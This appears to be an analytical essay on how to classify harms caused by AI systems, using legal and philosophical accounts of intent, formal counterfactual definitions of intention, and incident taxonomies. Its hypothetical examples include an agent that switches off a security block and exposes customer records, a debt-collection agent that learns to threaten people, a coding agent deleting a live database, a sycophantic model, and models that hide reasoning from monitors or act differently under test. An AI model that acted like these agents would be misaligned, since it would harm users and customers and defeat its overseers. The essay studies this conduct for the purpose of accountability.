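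3. Worse than expected: the creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk. An email assistant earns more approval when it makes its users nervous, so it learns to encourage secrecy and fear of giving offence. A mediation tool settles officials' short-term quarrels while making treaties ever more complicated, and over the years trade declines and wars become more frequent.
4. Willful indifference: the creators expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm. A company's automated testing finds that it can gain users by leading them to create problems for each other that only its products solve. Some employees object, an outside audit can't make sense of the system, and the company carries on.
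5. Criminal weaponization: the creators intend harm and are not acting for a state. Critch and Russell think this needs no story. They mention delivery-drone software that somebody alters to carry explosives.
6. State weaponization: the creators intend harm and act for a state. This has no story either, but they warn that the technology for casualty-free battles between drones is not far from technology for killing people in large numbers.

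Misuse easily covers criminal weaponization, and it covers state weaponization if the state's purpose is wrongful. The email assistant is a clear case of an accident, since it learned behaviour that nobody wanted. The advice chatbot fits the accident category less well, because it gave the kind of advice its makers intended, and they were surprised only by how many people listened to it.

Dividing AI harms into misuse and accidents leaves out willful indifference and diffusion of responsibility. Willful indifference, the case Krueger complained about, counts as misuse only if misuse includes any unethical use. Diffusion of responsibility is a more basic problem. Calling something an accident requires comparing a system's behaviour with what its makers intended, but Critch and Russell point out that there may be no well-defined intent when people build several systems with different objectives.

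The questions in *TASRA*'s decision tree are about a technology's creators, so the tree doesn't handle harm by users well. A fraudster who uses an ordinary chatbot did not create it, and its creators did not intend fraud. Taken literally, the tree puts his crime under one of the middle types rather than criminal weaponization. Yet *TASRA* discusses criminal weaponization in terms of technology that "falls into the hands of people looking to cause trouble", which describes him well.

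The tree also requires a unified group to have a single expectation. In the story of the indifferent company, some employees expected harm and others presumably preferred not to think about it. The classification depends on what the company expected, which is unclear.

### When a group intends what its members do not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher John Searle in which people scattered around a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. A dance troupe could make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle attributes the difference to what they intend.

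Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of the intentions of individuals. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint it entirely green and the other entirely purple, and neither is willing to compromise, they do not share the intention. On this account, a group cannot share an intention that its members lack, so the fraudster and his freelancers have no shared intention, and neither do the trading firms.

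It is less clear what follows for a person directing a team of agents. Bratman's *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008) limits the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. Two people singing a duet qualify, but an orchestra with a conductor does not, and a user giving orders to agents is much more like the conductor. Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) still presents it as an account of small-scale organisation.

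Philip Pettit argues that some groups really have minds of their own. He uses voting puzzles like this one. Three colleagues must decide whether to take the train from the airport, and agree to take it only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails on exactly one point, and each picks a different point, so all three would vote against the train. But if they vote on each point separately, every point passes by two to one, and a group that follows those results will take the train.

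A company's directors could release an AI product in the same way. If they vote separately on whether it is safe, lawful and useful enough, it may go on sale even though every director thinks it shouldn't. Critics reply that this doesn't require a group mind, because each member intends the group to follow its procedure, and those intentions explain what the group does. This dispute may not matter for classifying harm. Every director knows that the product is going on sale, and if they also know that it is virtually certain to injure people, each has oblique intent, whatever the board intends as a body.

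The question of group minds matters more when no individual did anything very wrong. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. List, who developed his account of group agency with Pettit, thinks an organised group can be responsible over and above its members. The group must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and control its choices. A company might meet these conditions, but a crowd in a freak stampede does not, and the trading firms in the flash crash look more like the crowd.

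Having nobody to blame may be undesirable, but List does not treat that as proof that the group is responsible, and in the stampede nobody is responsible.

Dennis Thompson thinks it matters much less whether groups have minds, since a state can fine an organisation either way, and individuals will feel the consequences. He is known for the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision in different ways. Since Thompson (1980), he has argued for holding individuals responsible based on whether their conduct helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

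He rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. If it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. The same reasoning applies to structural risk. Each actor may be replaceable, but that alone does not make them innocent.

Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Investigators may be able to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling a well, even if they can't say who caused the damage from the resulting oil spill. He admits that this approach has limits, because the harm may be greater than all the individual faults combined, even after everyone who deserves blame has received it.

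### Where the chain ends

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that every harm has a final responsible party. He relies on Promise Theory, which describes systems made of independent agents, whether people or programs. Its basic rule is that no agent can make promises on another's behalf. Burgess derives from this a Downstream Principle, which makes whoever receives something responsible for accepting it. Under this principle, a language model does not have to answer a prompt, and the software around it does not have to act on the answer. If the software does act, it is responsible for the tools it uses.

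Burgess concludes that in a system of many agents, the chain of responsibility may have "no unique and logical end". Deriving such an end would require shared axioms, which he thinks may not exist. He adds that a decision may not be traceable to any particular human, because the system's effective design changes from one request to the next.

This seems to conflict with his statement that an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for it. He also gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain at all. His rule about owners identifies a single responsible company when one company owns every agent involved. When the agents belong to different companies, it identifies several and provides no way to rank them, so it supports his conclusion but is less useful to a court.

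The Downstream Principle is also a poor guide to blame. A hijacked agent is downstream of the text the attacker planted, so the principle makes it responsible for accepting the instruction, much as the victim of a scam would be responsible for believing it. The principle works better as advice about where to put a safeguard, because a developer can build an agent that refuses suspicious instructions but can't stop strangers from writing them.

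### The debt collectors with more hands

In the invented debt-collection business, intent and knowledge can be spread along a chain. Suppose a developer built two agents, a collection agency deployed them, and a clerk at a lender uses them. One agent compiles a profile of each debtor. The other writes letters and adjusts its wording according to who pays. On Monday the clerk tells the agents to get the March accounts settled by Friday. By Thursday, forty debtors with a past arrest on file have received letters threatening to have them arrested again.

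| Actor | What it wanted, or its task | What it knew, or had on record | What it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | letters that adapt to what gets a response | short deadlines had pushed the letter agent towards threats in tests | what deadlines customers would set, and what their files contained |
| Deployer (the agency) | full profiles, so that it could offer easier terms to people in difficulty | the files mentioned past arrests | the developer's test results |
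| User (the clerk) | payment by Friday | the deadline was tight | how either agent worked |
| Profile agent | complete profiles | which debtors had been arrested | what the letters would say |
| Letter agent | payment by Friday | the profiles, and which wordings had brought in money | that the agency had no power to have anyone arrested |

None of the three human parties intended the threats. The developer comes closest to recklessness, because it had seen the problem in tests and released the agent without passing on the results. The agency may have been negligent in not asking for the results. The clerk did very little wrong. Yet anyone who could have read the whole third column could have predicted the threats.

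The developer, agency and lender are more organised than a stampede because contracts connect them, but they have no common procedure for making decisions. If all these people worked for a single firm, that firm might be responsible in its own right, on List's view. If the firm were then split into three companies, that agent would no longer exist, even though the people, files and letters would be the same. A business worried about blame would therefore have a reason to split itself up.

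### A record for each actor

A defender of the human-intent test can reply that it still works despite these objections if investigators apply it to each actor separately. They can record what each party wanted and knew, as in the table, rather than classify the whole event under one heading. They would then classify a hijacking as theft by the attacker and, at worst, carelessness by the owner. This reply removes the main fault in sorting by the operator's intent alone.

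However, it requires far more evidence. Recording each party's purpose, what they knew and what they should have known takes nine entries for the three human parties here, before anyone looks at the agents' logs. In the Uber case, gathering this evidence took a federal investigation. The debtors in this example would have only the letters, and as Chocron and colleagues point out, people harmed by an agent often can't tell which account the agent belongs to.

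Burgess thinks investigators can still locate the source of a behaviour if they have a fixed and detailed enough description of what each agent promised to do. But somebody has to record this before the harm occurs. People who expect records of what they knew to be used against them will be tempted to write less down and ask fewer questions.

Naming individuals can also endanger an investigation. The commission on the September 11 attacks declined to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this decision had a serious drawback, because an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is an inadequate guide for later decision makers.

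Separate entries for each party's purpose don't settle whether an incident is misuse, so anyone counting cases needs a rule for combining them. If one wrongful purpose is enough, the hijacking and the flash crash are both misuse, the crash because of one malicious trader. If only the deployer's purpose counts, neither is misuse.

When none of the entries contains a wrongful purpose, adding detail will not produce one. For such cases, Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for finding and correcting defects in how an organisation works. They have to be independent enough to resist pressure and close enough to the work to understand it, and he concedes that these requirements can conflict. He also acknowledges the irony of adding more people to solve a problem of many hands. In the debt-collection case, the agency could appoint someone to obtain the developer's test results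 before the agents go into service. If the same threats went out the following March, that person could not use "nobody told me" as an excuse.

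## Formal definitions of a system's goals and intentions

In the last version of the debt-collection story, none of the people wanted anyone threatened. The letter agent wrote the threats anyway, because it had a record of which wordings brought in money. An investigator could therefore apply the system-goal test, which looks at what the agent was pursuing rather than what the people wanted. The test needs a clearer idea of what it means for software to pursue something than everyday speech provides. Some researchers rely on the system's knowledge. Others define intention mathematically, or score systems by how intentional their behaviour looks.

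### What the system knew

Rohin Shah, who defended the word "accident" in the comments on Krueger's post, later led a large group at Google DeepMind that classified the risks without using the word. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes four areas of risk.

- Misuse: a user "intentionally instructs the AI system" to do something harmful that its developer did not intend.
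- Misalignment: the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
- Mistakes: a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the system did not know that it would.
- Structural risks: several people, organisations or systems produce the harm between them, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

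The scheme splits the old accident category into misalignment and mistakes. Threats that the debt-collection agent has learned to make are misalignment if the developer never intended them, while threats pasted in from an old template are more like a mistake. Google DeepMind (2025) still called the mistakes "accidents" when it announced the paper.

Shah and colleagues chose the areas because each calls for different defences, and they say that the areas overlap and leave gaps. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. A company that builds a tool for fraudsters seems to fit none of the areas, because nobody acts against the developer's intent and stopping that one company would have prevented the harm. Their definition of misalignment also requires harm, whereas in the wider sense of the word, a system can be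 misaligned by departing from its developer's intentions without hurting anyone.

Most of the difficulty is in "knowingly", which has a very broad meaning here. A system knows about a harm if it causes the harm for an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put this factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. For example, if a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke counts as a mistake.

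Under this definition, a lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, because part of the model responds to the applicant's group. But most people would hesitate to say that such a model knows it is doing harm, let alone that it is trying to.

The broad definition is still useful in practice, because an overseer who knew everything the system knew, and judged it correctly, could reject a misaligned output before it hurt anyone. Inspecting the chatbot, however, would not have revealed the funeral. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as checking each action with a separate system and introducing the AI in stages.

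Knowing that an action will cause harm is different from aiming at the harm. A man who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money knows that the passengers will die, but their deaths are a side effect of his plan. A system that did the same would be misaligned under DeepMind's definition, even though it was not aiming at the deaths. The system-goal test therefore needs a definition that separates purposes from side effects.

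### A counterfactual definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention formally in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, someone who takes an action intends an outcome if they would not have taken the action if it had not affected that outcome.

The trolley problem illustrates the difference between intended and unintended outcomes. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main line, and only the collision with the man stops the trolley from reaching the five. To test whether the bystander intends the collision, suppose it would happen whatever he did. On the ordinary side track, he would still pull the lever because the five would otherwise die, so he does not intend the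 collision. On the loop, he could leave the lever alone because the collision itself would save the five, so he does intend it. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case.

The formal version assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an action's results weighted by their probability. With the notation slightly simplified, an agent who does *a* intends to affect *O* if

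Σ Pr(*s*) · U(*a*, *s*) ≤ max over *a′* of Σ Pr(*s*) · U(*a′*, *s*, with *O* as under *a*)

Here *s* is a causal setting, meaning one complete possibility for how the world works and what state it is in. Pr(*s*) is the probability the agent assigns to that setting before acting, and Σ sums over all settings. U is the agent's utility. The alternatives *a′* come from a reference set of other actions, and *O* is one or more variables describing the outcome.

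The left side is what the action is worth as things stand. The right side is what the best alternative would be worth if *O* were going to turn out just as it does under *a*. If the right side is at least as large, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer *a*, so *O* must have been its reason. Sometimes several variables have to be fixed together before the inequality holds. The definition allows this, but only if the set is minimal, so that no variable is in it merely for the ride. (To intend a particular value of *O*, the agent must also think that the action could produce this value, and the value must be at least as good for it as the others the action could produce.)

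### The blocked folder

A hypothetical agent has to finish a sales report tonight and needs data from a folder behind a security block. It can ask the administrator for access or switch off the block. There is a 60% chance that the administrator is at her desk and grants the request in time. Switching off the block always works, but it opens the folder, which also contains customers' records, to everyone on the network. There is a 30% chance that a stranger reads the records before anyone restores the block.

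The agent gains 10 points from a finished report and loses 1 point for the effort of switching off the block. Nothing else matters to it. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and bypassing is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent bypasses the block.

To find out what the agent intended, we can hold each result at the value it has when the agent bypasses the block, then calculate what asking would be worth. If asking would be worth at least 9, that result was part of the agent's reason for bypassing the block.

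| Result of the bypass | Value of asking if this result were fixed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| the report gets finished | 10 | intended, as the end |
| the agent reads the data | 10 | intended, as a means |
| the block is off | 10 | intended, as a means |
| a stranger may read customers' records | 6 | side effect |
| the agent has no permission | 0 | side effect |

If the block were off anyway, the agent could read the folder whether or not the administrator replied, so asking would be worth the full 10 points. Holding the stranger's behaviour fixed doesn't help the agent finish its report, so asking is still worth 6. Asking is useless if permission is impossible. The inequality treats ends and means alike, but the report counts as the end because only it earns points directly.

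Considering sets of results matters when an agent has more than one reason for acting. Suppose training has penalised the agent for interrupting people, so each request lowers its score by 5 points and asking is now worth only 1. Asking would be worth 10 − 5 = 5 if the data were guaranteed, and 6 if interrupting carried no penalty. Both values are below the 9 that bypassing the block is worth, so testing one result at a time would identify no reason for the bypass. With both changes, asking is worth 10. The agent therefore intended both to get the data and to avoid interrupting anyone, and it would still bypass the block if a developer removed only one of these reasons.

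### Choosing the description

The table classifies the same event differently depending on how the harm is described. If the harm is that the agent left customers' records open to the whole network, the agent intended it, because switching off the block means leaving the records open. If the harm is that a stranger read the records, it was a side effect. A company that wanted to call the harm unintended would presumably choose the second description.

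The problem is worse with "the agent read the data without permission". If the reading and the missing permission are modelled as two variables, a modeller will find that the agent intended only the reading, because the missing permission adds nothing to the agent's reason and the minimality rule removes it. A modeller who uses a single variable for "reading without permission" will find that the agent intended it, because fixing that variable gives the agent its data. Both can apply the definition correctly to the same agent and the same points.

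No formula can determine which variables to use, so an investigator should choose them before seeing the verdicts. A reasonable starting point is whatever the rule or safeguard was protecting. The administrator added the block to control who could open the folder, so a natural description of the harm is that the folder was open, even if no stranger ever looked inside.

The definition also has trouble with a more considerate agent. Suppose the agent now loses 5 points if a stranger reads the records. Bypassing is worth 9 − 0.3 × 5 = 7.5, which is still better than asking, so it goes ahead. The leak is still a side effect. This agent foresees a harm that counts against its action, and accepts the risk because the report is worth more. It is in much the same position as Krueger's reckless company, and the strict system-goal test puts it together with an agent that could not have known about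 the records. (The penalty would have to exceed 10 points before asking became the better choice. With the penalty at 5, asking would be better only if the administrator granted more than 75% of requests in time.)

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate measure that covers unintended harm. The degree of blameworthiness of an action for an outcome, compared with some alternative, is

δ × (N − *k*) / N

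where δ is how much more likely the action made the outcome, *k* is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, and N sets how much of an excuse a high cost provides. Neither δ nor *k* can fall below zero. N must be larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The overall degree is the highest result across all the alternatives. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made the maximum possible difference to whether Tom died, but the cost of acting was so high that we do not usually blame him.

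The original blocked-folder agent raised the chance that a stranger would read the records from zero to 0.3 when it bypassed the block, and asking would have had no higher cost. Its blameworthiness for the leak is therefore 0.3, although it did not intend the leak. If the cost of asking had been 5 points higher than that of bypassing, and N were 20, its blameworthiness would fall to 0.225. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

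These probabilities are the agent's own, so an agent that never considered strangers would score zero for the leak, whether its oversight was negligent or blameless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by assuming that the agent's beliefs are reasonable. That assumption is sensible, but disputes about negligence are mostly about whether the agent's beliefs were reasonable.

### From actions to policies

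An agent usually makes many decisions, and a single one may give a poor picture of how it behaves. Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, apply the same counterfactual idea to an agent's policy, meaning the rule that determines what it does in each situation. In outline, an agent with policy π intends to influence a variable *X* if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with *X* as under π]

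where E is the expected value and U is the agent's utility. The left side is how well the agent expects to do with its actual policy. The right side is how well it would do with the alternative if *X* still took the values that π would have given it. As before, other variables may have to be fixed along with *X*, and the set must contain nothing unnecessary.

Suppose the blocked-folder agent has time to ask first and switch off the block only if nobody answers. This policy is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, which is better than always bypassing. A second policy, asking and never bypassing, is normally worth 6, but it would be worth 10 if the block were off on exactly the occasions when the first policy would have switched it off. So the agent still intends to switch off the block, as a fallback. The leak is still a side effect, because fixing the stranger's behaviour leaves the second policy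 at 6.

This agent would look obedient in 60% of runs, and a stranger would read the records in only 12%. Anyone who judged the agent by one quiet evening would probably conclude that it respected the block.

### Scoring intention

Both definitions need to know the agent's utility, and nobody can simply look this up for a large language model. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, avoids the problem by comparing what an agent did with what it could have done. His thesis models the surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities. For any event, one can then calculate the highest and lowest probability that an agent could have given it, P_max and P_min. The measures are

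agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P_π is the probability of the event under the agent's actual policy π. High agency means that the agent could strongly affect whether the event happened. A quotient near 1 means that it behaved almost as if it were trying to make the event happen, and a quotient near 0 means that it did nearly everything it could to prevent it. When both are high, there is evidence of intention. If a car hits a pedestrian who steps out too late for any driver to stop, agency is close to zero and the quotient says little about the driver. An investigator can then generate variations on the recorded events, for example with the pedestrian further away, and look at how the same driver behaves when it has more control.

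The blocked folder example shows a weakness in this approach. For the leak, P_max is 0.3 and P_min is 0, so agency is 0.3. The agent that always bypasses the block has a quotient of 1, the highest possible, even though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition classifies the leak as a side effect. The agent that asks first has a quotient of 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4. The quotient measures how far an agent's behaviour promoted an event, whether or not the event was the reason for the behaviour. The low agency gives some protection against wrongly concluding that the agent intended the leak, but agency would also be 1 if strangers were always reading the network.

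Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring the whole system. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives it 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, meaning behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight of later consequences
- volition, or starting actions beyond what the prompt asked for
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
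- coherence between means and ends.

An average score below 1 puts a system at level 0. Level 1 starts at 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3, and level 4, the highest, at 3.6. Evaluators would get the scores from planning exercises, tasks with several tools, and tests that disturb the system midway. Chiappetta and Mahari describe a hypothetical system that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises them without being told to, and anticipates legal risks. They score it at about 3.0, or level 3, and suggest that a lawyer should approve its important clauses.

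The paper has no experimental results yet and describes its test as a proposal that still needs validation. It also acknowledges that systems might game the test and that human scorers might disagree.

Even a well-validated score would be of limited use for classifying harm, because it measures the system rather than the event. The blocked-folder agent would have the same score for the report it wanted and the leak it did not want. Averaging can also hide a low score on the dimension that matters most. A system with full marks for purpose, volition and temporal commitment, 3 for coherence and none for foresight also averages 3.0, yet it would not foresee most of the harms it caused. Chiappetta and Mahari do consider the dimensions separately when they choose safeguards, but one of their suggestions is to reduce a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans. That would lower its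 score, but it might also make the system worse at avoiding accidents.

The score makes more sense as a guide to how closely people should supervise a system, which is what its designers mainly want it for.

### Working backwards from the harm

People usually classify AI harm after something has gone wrong. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that outcomes alone cannot establish misalignment, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may never cause any. He also distrusts the word "unintended", since an intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or whatever the user would have endorsed. Unless someone has fixed which of these counts, people can later call almost any harm unintended and explain every failure as misalignment.

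Großmann gives the example of an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in the year 2000. The system would reasonably have counted as aligned given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later caused severe harm to society, a test based on consequences would classify the system as misaligned in retrospect. It is also unclear how long to wait before deciding. Großmann prefers to set the target beforehand, as in negligence law, where courts judge conduct by what someone could have known at the time.

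The blocked folder example supports his claim. A second agent, a spy, could care nothing about the report but gain 20 points if a stranger reads the customers' records. Bypassing the block is worth 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 to it, and asking is worth nothing, so it always bypasses. Both agents therefore act the same way every night, finishing the same reports and letting strangers read the records equally often. The spy's only goal is the leak, which is a side effect for the first agent, but a thousand nights of activity logs would not show which agent was which.

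Changing the circumstances would distinguish the two agents. If somebody gives both of them the data by another route, the first stops using the bypass, while the spy continues. The first stops because finishing the report is worth 10 points without the bypass and only 9 with it. This experiment applies the counterfactual definition and requires no access to the agents' points.

Specifying beforehand what people intend a system to do is harder than Großmann's legal comparison suggests. Nobody instructs a report-writing agent not to open a folder to the entire network. If only explicit instructions count, the bypass was not misaligned, but including unstated wishes will tempt people to reconstruct them afterwards. Still, some evidence of intention exists before any harm occurs, including a developer's written rules, an administrator's past refusals, and the block itself, which somebody put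 there to keep people out. An investigator can rely on this evidence without guessing what everyone would have wanted.

### When the system explains itself

A model can give a wrong account of its reasons without deliberately lying. This is true both when an agent is asked why it did something and when it writes out its reasoning before acting, as many models do. Using these accounts is still easier than applying a formal definition, and people read agents' messages for signs of motive after the incidents of 2026.

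Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument. Some users said they liked the argument, and others said they disliked it. The model's verdict matched the user's opinion 80% of the time. This result doesn't show how often the model would have agreed anyway, but in the example the paper reproduces, the model tells one user that the argument is strong and another that the same argument is unconvincing. Its comments discuss the argument but don't mention the user's opinion, even though that opinion changed the verdict.

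Shah and colleagues also imagine a trading system that is rewarded in training for making money and punished only when it is caught trading on inside information. This training may select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent step. Its explanation would then be sincere but would not reveal the fraud. This is one reason they count factors that a model cannot verbalise as part of what it knows.

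Großmann cites work in which monitoring models' written reasoning helped researchers detect misbehaviour, but training models against the monitors could teach them to conceal it. Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can suggest experiments. If the blocked-folder agent writes that the administrator is away and the report is due, researchers can test whether those circumstances affect its behaviour. The results would be better evidence than the agent's explanation.

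### Whether there is a goal to find

Some experts think AI systems have no goals to define. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds, in which participants could read each other's anonymous comments and revise their answers. One of the 24 risks was AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". According to an AI-generated summary that the panel saw, some participants argued that AI has no true goals. One attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another thought no AI tools were yet advanced enough to create their own goals.

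Another expert objected that this view of agency was inflexibly anthropomorphic. Even if a model only imitates language, it can take harmful actions that no human intended, and this expert chose to call that pursuing a goal. The expert gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's live database. The agent was presumably working through a checklist for a larger task a person had set, such as moving the data to a new system. Deleting the table was part of the agent's plan but conflicted with what the person wanted.

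Goals need not resemble human ones, as the objection holds, but the expert's definition is too broad. If every unintended action counts as pursuing a goal, then the joke at the funeral does too, and there is no distinction between misalignment and mistakes. The deletion could be either misalignment or a mistake. If the agent deleted the table because the old data was preventing it from finishing, the deletion was a means to that end. If it mistook the live database for a test copy, losing the company's data was no part of its reason for the deletion.

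Only a few comments are available, so it is unclear how common each view was. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts, on average, gave this risk a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical safeguards. The average includes some who thought it could be "rapidly catastrophic" and others who thought it implausible for current designs.

The best reply to the sceptics is that the system-goal test does not depend on whether software has a mind. Chiappetta and Mahari define intentionality as a pattern of behaviour, and explicitly do not claim that AI systems are conscious or morally responsible. The experiment with the two agents needs no such claim either, because it compares what a system does when a result depends on its action with what it does when the result is guaranteed. Someone who is certain that software has no mind can still make that comparison.

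A drawback of this standard is that very simple machines meet it. A thermostat turns on the heating and would not do so if the room were already warm, so by this standard it intends to warm the room. That is harmless as long as the word "intends" serves only to predict what a machine will do and to choose a remedy. Intention in this sense would be a bad reason to blame the thermostat, and it does not excuse the person who set it.

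For the debt-collection agent, an investigator could simulate debtors who pay regardless of what the letters say. If the threats stop, they were a means of getting money. If they continue, they may come from an old template, or training may have made them a habit that persists even when they are no longer useful. The simulation has to be convincing, because an agent that can recognise a test might write polite letters to the simulated debtors and go on threatening the real ones. Großmann cites a study in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often when tested.

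## Sorting by outcome alone

Counting the debt-collection agent's forty letters is much easier than finding out why it wrote them. People who keep records of AI harm have built several classifications that come close to the outcome test.

### Incidents and hazards

The OECD's definition draws on a comparison of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms:

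- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. If harm has happened, however small, the event is an incident instead. Wrongly charging a customer twenty dollars is therefore an incident, while almost blacking out a city is a hazard.

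Intent doesn't affect the classification, because "use" includes intentional and unintentional misuse. All four versions of the debt collector's story are therefore incidents. Perset and Aranda also define serious incidents, which include deaths, and disasters, which disrupt a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. They let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported AI harms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors deciding what to include to ask whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. Editors answer based on what sources allege, because the database does not independently establish every fact.

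A near harm must be an event that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. An event stopped by a built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't count. This rule differs from the OECD's, which classes near misses as hazards. The table applies the OECD's wording to four examples from the database's guide.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD definition |
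|---|---|---|
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | incident, as a near harm | hazard |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | usually not a near harm | hazard, if an injury was plausible |
| A bank employee stops the victim of a voice-cloning scam from sending money | incident, as a near harm | hazard |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on | usually an issue or a product error | hazard, if harm was plausible |

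Anyone who compares the number of incidents in the two collections is therefore partly comparing definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes this general point and gives a third definition, from the AIAAIC repository, which includes potential harm but requires a "sudden" event. That requirement could exclude harm that builds up over years.

### Nine kinds of harm

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy that started from AIAAIC's collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. It classifies harms but not their causes, so that the same categories will work for any technology. The nine types of harm are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and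 environmental. These divide into 69 specific harms, and one incident can involve several.

Annotators also mark each harm as actual or potential. A harm is actual if public sources explicitly report that it occurred, and potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. The debt collector's letters caused psychological harm and probably financial harm, since several people borrowed money to pay. But because the mark depends on what has been published as well as on what happened, a debtor's fear is at most a potential harm until she tells a journalist or a court that she was frightened.

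### Grading loss of control

Outcome schemes can also grade harm by size. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, do this for loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They use two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They propose three degrees:

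- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

In one event they discuss, a coding system wiped a company's live database after being told not to change anything. They think this could count as loss of control under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. On their own scale it would presumably be a Deviation.

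Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They converted the cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and doubling the cost of any event adds about two points. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. It comes from a threshold that the American government used for national-level cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation.

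They use the same cost figure to measure severity and persistence, so the two scores are always equal, and their graph has no separate place for an event that is severe but brief. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy, but consider the two measures close to equivalent for these scenarios. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none is a Deviation, the degree that includes the kind of event already happening.

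Other researchers have adopted the three degrees. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting loss of control from public information, uses them partly because "loss of control" is so broad that it technically covers both a chatbot getting around one of its own restrictions and a permanent takeover.

### Why look only at results

Outcomes are often easier to establish than intent. An empty bank account is good evidence of a loss even if nobody finds out why the money went. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly. Data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse. Sorting by outcome has a smaller advantage for intangible harms such as a loss of privacy.

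Stix and colleagues also had a practical reason for grouping their scenarios by outcome. Most of the scenarios involved several mechanisms, often cascading, which the researchers could not separate consistently. They had this difficulty even with published scenarios, where no defendant was concealing information. Someone investigating a real event may have much less information.

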